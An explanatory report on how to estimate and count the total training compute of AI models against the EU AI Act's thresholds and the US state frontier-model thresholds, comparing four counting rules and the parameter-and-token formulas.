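# Estimating the Total Compute of a Completed AI Training Run

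## What is being estimated, and why a threshold depends on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union and California already use this total to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties, and New York and Illinois will start doing so in January 2027.

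Developers and the reviewers who check their figures usually calculate total training compute rather than measure it directly. They work from quantities such as the size of the model, the amount of data, the hours the chips ran, or the electricity the chips used. The formulas are short, but most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs right, and an input error matters most when the estimate falls near a legal threshold.

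### From chips and data to a number of operations

FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works, while FLOP means a total number of operations. Many papers write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either one, so readers often have to tell from context which one the writer meant.

The models are neural networks, which are very large formulas containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The training data consist of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and small pieces of other data in other models. For each batch of tokens, the chips perform a forward pass, in which they compute the model's prediction, and then a backward pass, in which they calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. The training software then adjusts the parameters and moves on to the next batch. In the simplest designs, the chips do arithmetic with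 every parameter for every token, so the total compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The other way to estimate the total starts from the hardware. An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). Its peak performance is the manufacturer's stated maximum speed in a given number format. Chips in real runs stay well below that peak because they wait for data and for one another, and utilization is the share of the peak that they reach. A second example in the guidelines assumes 50% utilization over 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which has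 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Converting the hours to seconds and multiplying the three figures gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission prints 6.5). At the same speed, 10,000 such chips would need under six hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, about 23 days to reach 10^25 and nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

The first stage of a training run, pretraining, normally takes most of the compute and teaches the model to predict a huge body of general data. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, selected dataset to suit its intended use. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make better-graded answers more likely. The later stages used to be small enough to neglect. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues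 (2025) put them at roughly 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that share, a developer that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining would finish at about 1.06 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold.

### The thresholds

Legislators want to identify the most capable models before harm occurs, but capability is hard to measure in advance, so they use compute as a proxy. The European Commission reasons that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that this figure is an imperfect proxy for capability.

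The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines on interpreting the EU's AI Act. A model above it that can generate language, or generate images or video from text, normally counts as a "general-purpose AI model", and its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count if it can only transcribe speech.

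The higher threshold is in the Act itself. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other criteria.

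The American laws share one definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a broadly trained general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier model's developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

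New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, uses the same 10^26 definition in its text as introduced. Developers that cross the threshold must produce a transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

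Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the definition. The engrossed version requires large developers that cross the threshold to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and to publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In late 2026, therefore, only the two European thresholds and California's are in force.

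None of the three state texts requires a transparency report to include training compute. The required contents are release date, languages, intended uses and similar matters, plus risk assessments for large developers. An outsider who wants to know whether a model passed 10^26 operations may therefore have no official figure to start from. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

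### What the EU may demand

European law requires more documentation. According to Erben and colleagues, Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require every provider of a general-purpose model to record the computational resources used in training (for instance as a number of FLOP), the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give this record to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. Free and open-source models are exempt under certain conditions unless they pose systemic risk, so a reviewer may find no such record for an open model below 10^25 FLOP.

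The notification for a model above 10^25 must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider reached it and any approximations it made. Providers may choose their method, within the Commission's 30% error margin.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can request information, evaluate a model itself, request corrective measures, including recalling the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model passes the threshold and its provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider for failing to notify. To do that, it needs its own estimate of the training compute, or at least good reason to doubt the provider's.

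### Before the run and after it

Legal thresholds first apply to a forecast of the total. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run starts, because they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking their usage during training. The California law likewise covers a developer who has begun training and intends to use enough compute to qualify.

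A forecast is based on the number of chips reserved, the utilization seen in small trial runs, an allowance for hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned durations. But a developer can stop a disappointing run early or extend a promising one, and careful arithmetic can't predict that decision. Hardware failures appear to matter less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues report an estimate that this lowered utilization by only about 1%.

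Once a training run is over, the chips have performed a definite number of operations, and an estimate can use actual hours from logs instead of planned hours. The estimate may still be wrong because records may be incomplete, the hours may include idle time or failed attempts, and two people may disagree about which operations to count. The developer may also have an interest in a low figure. These problems do not go away with time, and they can get worse if logs are lost. Estimates for older models deserve particular suspicion because providers who placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and many of them will have trained it with no legal duty to keep such records.

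Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer's knowledge of the total improves:

1. infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training
2. architectural design, 1 to 3 months before
3. scaling experiments, which are small trial runs, 2 to 6 weeks before
4. commitment of resources to pretraining, up to 2 weeks before
5. the start of training
6. its completion, typically 2 to 6 months later

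They recommend notification at the fourth point, when confidence is already high and most of the compute has not yet been used. For the sixth, they say final compute usage is known "with complete certainty" and list "perfect accuracy in reporting" as the advantage.

That claim needs testing, and the study itself contains reasons to doubt it. According to its chapter on measurement, the available methods yield "only an approximation" because driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect the count. According to its chapter on verification, a figure from hardware and a figure from parameters can differ by up to a factor of 2. If a run is reconstructed at 10^24 FLOP, a gap of that size would still leave it below the EU's higher threshold. If it is reconstructed at 7 × 10^24, the other method could give 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold and would bring a notification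 duty and a possible fine.

Perhaps the table means only that a developer with all its data knows its own figure well enough for practical purposes. This weaker claim is more plausible, and the study does argue that major developers keep careful accounts of what they spend on compute and how efficiently they use it. There is also a way to check the claim from outside. If a finished run does determine the total, then records of different kinds, held by different parties and counted under the same rule, should give nearly the same number. The gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain the total is, though a small gap is weaker evidence when all the records come from one company.

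### The records and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Model design files, training configuration, technical documentation | Developer; the AI Office on request | Parameters, planned tokens, the developer's own total |
| Training logs and profiler output | Developer | Tokens actually processed, speed, utilization |
| Cluster and job-scheduling records | Developer or cloud provider | Number and type of accelerators, hours in use |
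| Cloud invoices and workload data | Cloud provider; developer as customer | Accelerator-hours reserved or billed, hardware type |
| Chip purchase records and inventories | Chip vendor, data center owner, developer | Number of accelerators that could have taken part |
| Electricity readings | Data center operator, utility; developer's energy figure | Energy, and from it a range of accelerator-hours |
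| Model cards, papers, benchmark scores | Public | Stated parameters, tokens or chip-hours; otherwise a rough inference from performance |

The developer holds the most informative records and has the strongest reason to distort them. Erben and colleagues admit that comparing several figures from one developer can expose inconsistencies but cannot rule out a consistent fraud. Ruling that out would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware. Cloud providers can supply a more independent figure, since they already collect usage data for billing and performance monitoring. Their data mostly gives an upper bound, because a customer may use rented chips for more than one training run and for other work. Cloud providers are also less independent when they belong to the same company as the developer. It is unclear whether EU law lets the Commission compel them to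 hand over such data, and about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe.

A reviewer with some of these records first decides which operations belong in the total, because two correct counts made under different rules will differ. The reviewer then makes the two main counts, one from parameters and tokens and the other from accelerator-hours and utilization logs. Next, the reviewer uses cloud invoices and chip inventories to check whether the claimed hours fit the hardware the developer rented or owned, and the data center's power draw to limit how much work that hardware can have done. If the developer discloses little, the reviewer has to estimate from public traces and accept a much wider range. Finally, the reviewer combines the figures and compares the result, with its error, with the threshold.

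## Deciding which operations belong in the total

Developers do a lot of computing besides the main training run, and the counting rule determines how much of it counts toward the total.

A hypothetical developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a language model. Some of the training text is synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Generating it took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer has not published it. Reinforcement learning takes another 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a different version of the model, which it abandoned because that version was learning too slowly. The total is between 9 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on which operations the rule counts, and the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies inside that range.

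### Four counting rules

In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission says that, as a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. It starts from recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act. Under recital 111, cumulative compute covers work intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission thinks a complete list is impossible because methods vary so much and change so quickly. Providers may leave out some work, such as model evaluations and the training of certain helper models.

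This wide rule applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For a model without systemic risk, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model that used 9 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private synthetic data therefore stays below the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, although the two figures add up to 1.2 × 10^23.

Both the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its official download page give the date as 18 July 2025. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, and further down gives 28 April 2026 for what appear to be the same guidelines. The Swedish version of the download page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025),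 still showed the 2025 date on 25 August 2026 and listed no new edition. "2026" is almost certainly a mistake for 2025, so the annex of July 2025 is the one to use. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the provisions on general-purpose models running as planned.

In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which takes the form of two questions about any piece of computing:

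1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

Work counts if the answer to either question is yes. They prefer a test to a list of techniques because a list would need constant revision. The second question separates work that is useful only to this model from work that produces something reusable, such as a dataset. They would leave out the reusable work, just as nobody counts the effort behind an ordinary public dataset. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks about them. In the invented run, reinforcement learning is about 11% of what their test includes, so a provider might apparently leave it out and report 8 × 10^24.

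The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, proposed rules for measuring training compute in a May 2024 *Issue Brief*. The Forum would leave out discarded versions of a model and operations that chips repeat only to save memory. It would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If a developer makes several variants of one foundation model and each exceeds the threshold, the Forum would have it report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months. The brief does not cover synthetic data.

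At the other extreme, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for counting all the compute a developer spends on the project. They would include operations the model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero, as well as the compute used to create training data and to train versions the developer rejected. They allow two main exemptions. The first is for open resources the developer obtained free from others, partly because nobody can usually find out how much compute went into making them. The second is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as it does not make the model more capable.

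The invented run then comes out as follows, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 | no rule | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abandoned branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10.5 | 9 | 9 or 10.5 | 12.5 |

With the same measurements, the model is above the European threshold under the Commission's rule and below it under the JRC test. The highest total is 39% above the lowest, more than the 30% error that the Commission allows in an estimate.

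### Synthetic data and discarded samples

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generated private synthetic data, including those for samples the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10. If the invented developer kept one sample in ten and every sample took the same compute, the samples it kept would account for only 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Leaving out the discarded samples would bring the total down to 9.15 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

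Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This reason is sensible when a developer has gathered web text that includes unrecorded chatbot output, but weaker when the developer generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used. Under the annex's wording, the invented developer could apparently lower its total from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 by publishing its synthetic text, without changing the model. Casper and colleagues anticipate this and suggest that regulators still count resources the developer released shortly before it began the model, for example in the previous six months.

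Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whether the data is public or private. They regard generating it as a separate activity from training because a developer can store the data, use it years later and train quite different models on it. They add that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it, and that the compute needed for one good sample depends on how many bad ones the developer rejected. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 different models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed their compute.

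These difficulties apply to data that a developer bought or downloaded. They are much smaller for data it generated itself, because the Commission asks for the compute used to generate all the samples, not a figure for each one. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal also has a legal problem, since recital 111 names synthetic data generation as something to include. A provider that applied their test in a notification to the Commission would risk underreporting its compute.

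The compute used to generate synthetic data varies from model to model. The research organization Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter estimate that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pretraining budget, which they describe as a relatively extreme case. The boundaries of the category are also unclear, because developers use models to filter data, to add reasoning steps to mathematics problems and, in the case of Kimi K2, to write whole practice environments with their own tools, tasks and grading criteria. Most of this probably counts under the Commission's general rule, although the annex has no example of it. Epoch leaves synthetic data out of its estimates of training compute, so a reviewer can't directly compare them with a provider's figure for the 10^25 threshold.

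### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI lists three uses of compute that go into producing the student: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher's forward passes to generate the outputs. Training the teacher often takes by far the most compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

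The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but not the teacher's forward passes, which seem to fall under the general rule because they contribute to the student's capabilities. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. They would count a teacher's forward passes if the teacher supplies detailed outputs during the student's training, but leave out the training of a teacher that no longer changes. Their main reason for leaving it out is that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's training compute into a share of the student's capabilities.

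Casper and colleagues would count the teacher in full, unless it was someone else's open model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say DeepSeek improved the model by distilling from its more powerful R1 model and left the cost of training R1 out of that figure.

Excluding the teacher's training compute matters most when a developer releases only the student. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the student took 5 × 10^24, plus a little to generate the teacher's outputs, the released model can stay below the EU's higher threshold even though most of its knowledge comes from a run well above it. A reviewer who suspects this should ask which model supplied the training signal and how much compute that model's training took, even though the official total excludes that compute.

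### Reinforcement learning and its helper models

Rollouts, the answers a model produces during reinforcement learning, count toward the total under the test of Erben and colleagues, because they come from the model in its current state and are of little use to any other model. A reviewer who defines training very narrowly might leave them out, because they are forward passes and don't update the model by themselves.

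AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and about 10^11 learning from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The annex does not name rollouts, the games or answers a model generates to learn from, but they clearly contribute to capabilities, and the European Commission's general rule covers them. The proportions differ for a language model, where they depend on the number and length of the answers.

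It is less clear whether to count rejected rollouts. A developer may discard answers before the update, for example because every attempt at a question failed and comparing them would teach the model nothing. Erben and colleagues would let developers exclude work whose outputs never enter a parameter update, which seems to cover these answers. The Commission's reasoning about discarded samples suggests including them, since the developer had to generate the failed answers to find the successful ones.

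A reward model is a separate model that grades the main model's answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and other auxiliary models, although Epoch AI points out that a developer may generate millions of responses to build a reward model and that the quality of the grading largely determines what the main model learns. The exclusion covers only the reward model's own training, so the compute used to run it while training the main model probably counts.

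The Commission also excludes value functions, which predict how well an answer will score. Developers often train a value function alongside the main model, with each depending on the other. In a similar case, where one network generates images and another learns to detect them, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both because neither can improve without the other. By that reasoning, the value function should count too. If it is as large as the main model, it accounts for a noticeable share of the reinforcement-learning compute.

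Some of these distinctions make almost no difference to the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of a training stage for the open model Tülu 405B, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They exclude the compute for generating and grading the answers, which other developers could reuse, but include the compute for calculating the probabilities that the starting model assigned to each answer, which are of no use elsewhere. The compute they include for this stage is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. A reviewer can safely ignore an item this small and spend the time on synthetic data or rollouts.

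### Abandoned branches

Developers often train versions of a model that they never release. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the compute for these versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, comparing the lessons from a failed branch to those from earlier research, which nobody adds to a model's total either. Casper and colleagues reply that training, testing and retraining until something works is integral to developing a model.

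The European Commission excludes compute that enhances capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments in synthetic data. This is the closest item in the guidelines' annex to abandoned branches, which the annex does not mention by name. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 for the invented run assumes that its abandoned branch fits this description. If the developer had used text from that branch as training data, or averaged its weights into the final model, the exclusion would no longer apply to the compute used to produce that text or those weights. If an abandoned branch shares its early steps with the final model, the steps before the split count once and only the branch's later steps are excluded.

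The annex doesn't settle how to count compute when a developer trains several candidate models and picks the best. If there are five candidates at 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, the chosen model's own total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the project used 1.5 × 10^25. The four rejected candidates resemble failed experiments, which people learned from but which are excluded from the total. They also resemble the 90 discarded samples, which the Commission counts because the developer needed them to find the 10 good ones. The exclusion of failed experiments is probably the closer fit, because the rejected candidates supplied neither data nor weights, but a provider that relies on it should record that choice.

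### Merged and inherited weights

Developers can also build a model by combining the parameters, or weights, of several models, or by starting from existing weights. In both cases, the European Commission includes the compute used to train all the original weights. The annex has no exception for weights that another company published, but Casper and colleagues would exempt them.

Erben and colleagues also caution against counting the same compute twice. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each on different data with another 1 × 10^24 FLOP, and averages the resulting models. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the three models at 7 × 10^24 FLOP each would give 2.1 × 10^25, because it counts the shared pretraining three times. Averaging several saved versions from a single run adds almost no compute, since each version already includes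 the training of the previous one.

Erben and colleagues are less consistent about models assembled from separately trained parts. By default, they would count only the largest part, so joining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one larger model would give a total of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's wording gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues reason that joining models mostly reuses abilities the parts already have. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they know of no evidence that this is common. The rule is also hard to reconcile with their advice to add up the parts when a developer fuses separately trained models for text and images.

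The Frontier Model Forum treats several models as one if a developer combines them and then trains them further together, and all their compute then counts toward a single total. A chatbot and a safety filter that only run side by side remain two models with separate totals.

### Recomputation and number formats

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude this activation recomputation because it saves memory without improving the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues list the exclusion among the loopholes in the Forum's principles, but this is the weakest part of their case. A developer gains nothing by moving useful training into recomputation, because repeating a calculation doesn't train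 the model any further. Recomputation does increase the number of operations the chips execute, which matters when an estimate starts from logs.

Chips can store numbers in different formats, typically with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The Commission's rule counts each operation once, whatever the format. The Forum recommends the same, as do Erben and colleagues, who report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. A developer therefore cannot lower its total by switching to a format with fewer bits, although the run will finish sooner and use less energy.

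Erben and colleagues depart from this principle once, when they suggest that the operation count for BitNet could be about 38 times lower than an ordinary model's. BitNet is a design that replaces most multiplications with binary operations that use very little energy. The figure of 38 is the energy used by the ordinary operations divided by the energy used by BitNet's, so it doesn't measure how many operations took place. Under the Commission's rule, a reviewer should count the operations that the chips performed, however little energy each one used.

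### Gaming and auditing

Casper and colleagues argue for a broad rule mainly because of incentives. Once a law bases duties on a compute total, developers have a reason to move work into whatever the rule exempts. The hypothetical developer could publish its synthetic data, which would take 1.5 × 10^24 off its total under the Commission's rule. It could also train a larger teacher and a smaller student, or start several full-size runs and classify the ones it doesn't use as research. Erben and colleagues accept the general point and warn that any definition encourages designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Epoch AI adds that the problem can grow even without bad intent, as methods outside the usual count take up a larger share of the work.

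The objection to a wide total is that it is much harder to check. Reviewers can check the compute reported for the main training run against the model's size, data and hardware hours. They can't do this for the compute used to produce a dataset the developer bought, or for one model's share of a research project whose results went into several models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases will stay ambiguous. They would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but would require an itemized report that an auditor can inspect, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. Their proposed exemption for safety work would need the same scrutiny. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. The Commission has no safety exemption for work that updates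 parameters.

A broad rule also burdens honest developers. Erben and colleagues worry that counting every merged model in full could discourage a useful technique, since the counted compute would grow faster than the capabilities. A broad rule could also put a model over the threshold because its developer made mistakes that used a lot of compute, which is a poor reason to expect high capability.

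Both sides have reasonable arguments, and the itemized report partly satisfies both. If a developer lists pretraining, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, helper models and abandoned branches separately, a reviewer can apply any of the four rules to the same list. A single total doesn't allow that, and it hides the most useful fact about the invented run, that whether it is above or below 10^25 FLOP depends on whether the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data is counted.

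### California's definition

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's annex. Its definition of a frontier model counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It also counts integer operations, so a developer could not avoid the definition by training in an integer format. The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation, merged weights or abandoned branches.

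For a run ten times the size of the invented one, pretraining and reinforcement learning would come to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold of 10^26. Counting the generation of synthetic data would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A developer could argue that generating text with another model is neither part of the original training run nor a modification of the new model. On the wording alone, that is the more natural reading. The opposing argument is that the synthetic text was an essential input to the training run. The word "include" in the definition also suggests that its list may not be complete.

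New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same uncertainty will apply there in January 2027. For a run this close to 10^26, a reviewer should report both totals and say which reading of the definition gives each one.

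## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

After deciding which stages of training to count, a reviewer can estimate the operations in each stage from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. The usual formula, the 6ND rule, puts training compute at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation to compare models of very different sizes. In *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from chip-hours when the information is available, because working from chip-hours usually requires a guess about utilization.

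### Where the six comes from

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass data through a stack of similar layers. Most of their parameters are weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by its weights and adds up the products. In the forward pass, each weight is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights performs about 2N operations per token.

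The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each layer, the chips calculate how the error changes with each weight and how it changes with the layer's input. They need the second result to do the same calculations for the layer before. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations per token, which makes 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. For example, a layer that turns three numbers into two has six weights, so it takes 12 operations forward and 24 backward, or 36 in all.

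The rule leaves out some minor work, such as rescaling the numbers between layers and updating the weights after each batch. Even if the update took 20 operations per parameter, it would add only about one part in five million to the compute for a batch of 16 million tokens.

Confusing the units can cause a more serious error. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some profilers, the programs that count a model's operations, count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip manufacturers usually do when they state peak performance. A reviewer who mixes the two conventions could read a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 6 × 10^24 and wrongly place it below the EU's higher threshold.

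N also has two common definitions, which differ in whether they include the embedding table. This table stores a list of numbers for every possible token, and looking up a list takes no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, whereas the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice matters a lot for small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's definition lowers N by 94% for a model with 5 million parameters, but by only 8% for one with 902 million. For the largest models, the difference is about 1%.

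### Attention and long sequences

In the step called attention, each token receives information from other tokens in the same sequence, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. Attention multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by one another instead of by weights, so 6ND does not include these operations.

Suppose a model has L layers, represents each token by d numbers (its width) and processes sequences of S tokens. In each layer, the forward pass takes 2 × d × S operations to compare one token with S others, and another 2 × d × S to combine the information from them. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total per token is therefore 12 × d × S for each layer and 12 × L × d × S for the whole model.

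A language model learns to predict the next token, so a mask hides the later ones. The first token in a sequence can use one position and the last can use all S, so the average is about S/2. If the count covers only the visible positions, attention adds 6 × L × d × S operations per token, as *CWM* (2025) derives. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), some common formulas still include the masked positions, although the results there are zero by construction. A reviewer should therefore ask which version a developer used.

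In a standard transformer, N is about 12 × L × d². Dividing the halved attention term by 6N gives S / (12 × d), so attention matters more when sequences are long relative to the model's width. In a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 67% for sequences of 131,072.

Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because their models were much wider than one twelfth of the sequence length. The European Commission repeats this condition in a footnote to its guidelines, but compares one twelfth of the sequence length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Almost any language model passes that test. At 131,072 tokens, a model with 405 billion parameters passes it by a factor of 37 million, even if attention adds two thirds to its compute, so the width is the right quantity for reviewers to use.

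The attention length S can also be shorter than the sequence. Developers often pack several documents into one sequence and prevent tokens from attending to other documents. Four 2,048-token documents then need a quarter of the attention computation of one 8,192-token document. Some models also restrict attention in certain layers to a window of nearby tokens, and for those layers S is roughly the window size.

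### Active, frozen and reused parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) distinguishes total parameters, which grow with the number of experts in the model, from active parameters, which grow with the number of experts each token uses. The N in 6ND should count only active parameters, because experts do no arithmetic for tokens that aren't routed to them.

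A mixture-of-experts model's active parameter count is its total parameters minus those of the experts that a token does not use. Multiplying the total by the share of experts in use gives too low a figure. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts operations for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer. One sixteenth of 30 billion is 1.9 billion, but the model has about 3 billion active parameters, as its name indicates, because every token also uses the attention weights and embeddings, which are outside the experts.

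Parameters that the developer keeps frozen while training the rest of the model take four operations per token instead of six, because the chips don't calculate how to adjust them. Meta, for example, froze its Llama 3 language model while it trained an adapter for images. Erben and colleagues give the formula (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. Here "active" has to mean trainable, since a dense model uses all its parameters for every token and the formula would otherwise give 6ND, the same as full training. If a developer trains 10 billion parameters in a model of 400 billion, the formula gives 1.62 × 10^12 operations per token, compared with 2.4 × 10^12 for full training. Even the lower estimate can be too high, because the backward pass can stop at the first layer that contains trainable weights.

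Other models use each parameter many times. Convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, slide a small set of weights across a picture. Epoch AI gives the example of 16 filters, each measuring 5 × 5 × 5, that move in steps of two pixels over an image of 400 × 400 pixels. The filters contain 2,000 weights, and each weight is used at about 40,000 positions, so a forward pass takes about 1.6 × 10^8 operations instead of the 4,000 given by 2N. The guide's worked example gives 1.02 × 10^12 because it squares the height and width of the image and leaves out the size of the filters. The general formula in the guide's table gives about 1.6 × 10^8. A reviewer of an image model should count operations layer by layer and check the formula before using it.

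### Repeated data

Developers often train on the same text several times, and each repetition takes as much compute as the first. D is therefore the number of tokens processed, which can be much larger than the dataset. The European Commission cites a model with 2.6 billion parameters that processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens. This gives about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission reports 1.5 × 10^23), which is above the lower European threshold. Using the dataset size as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

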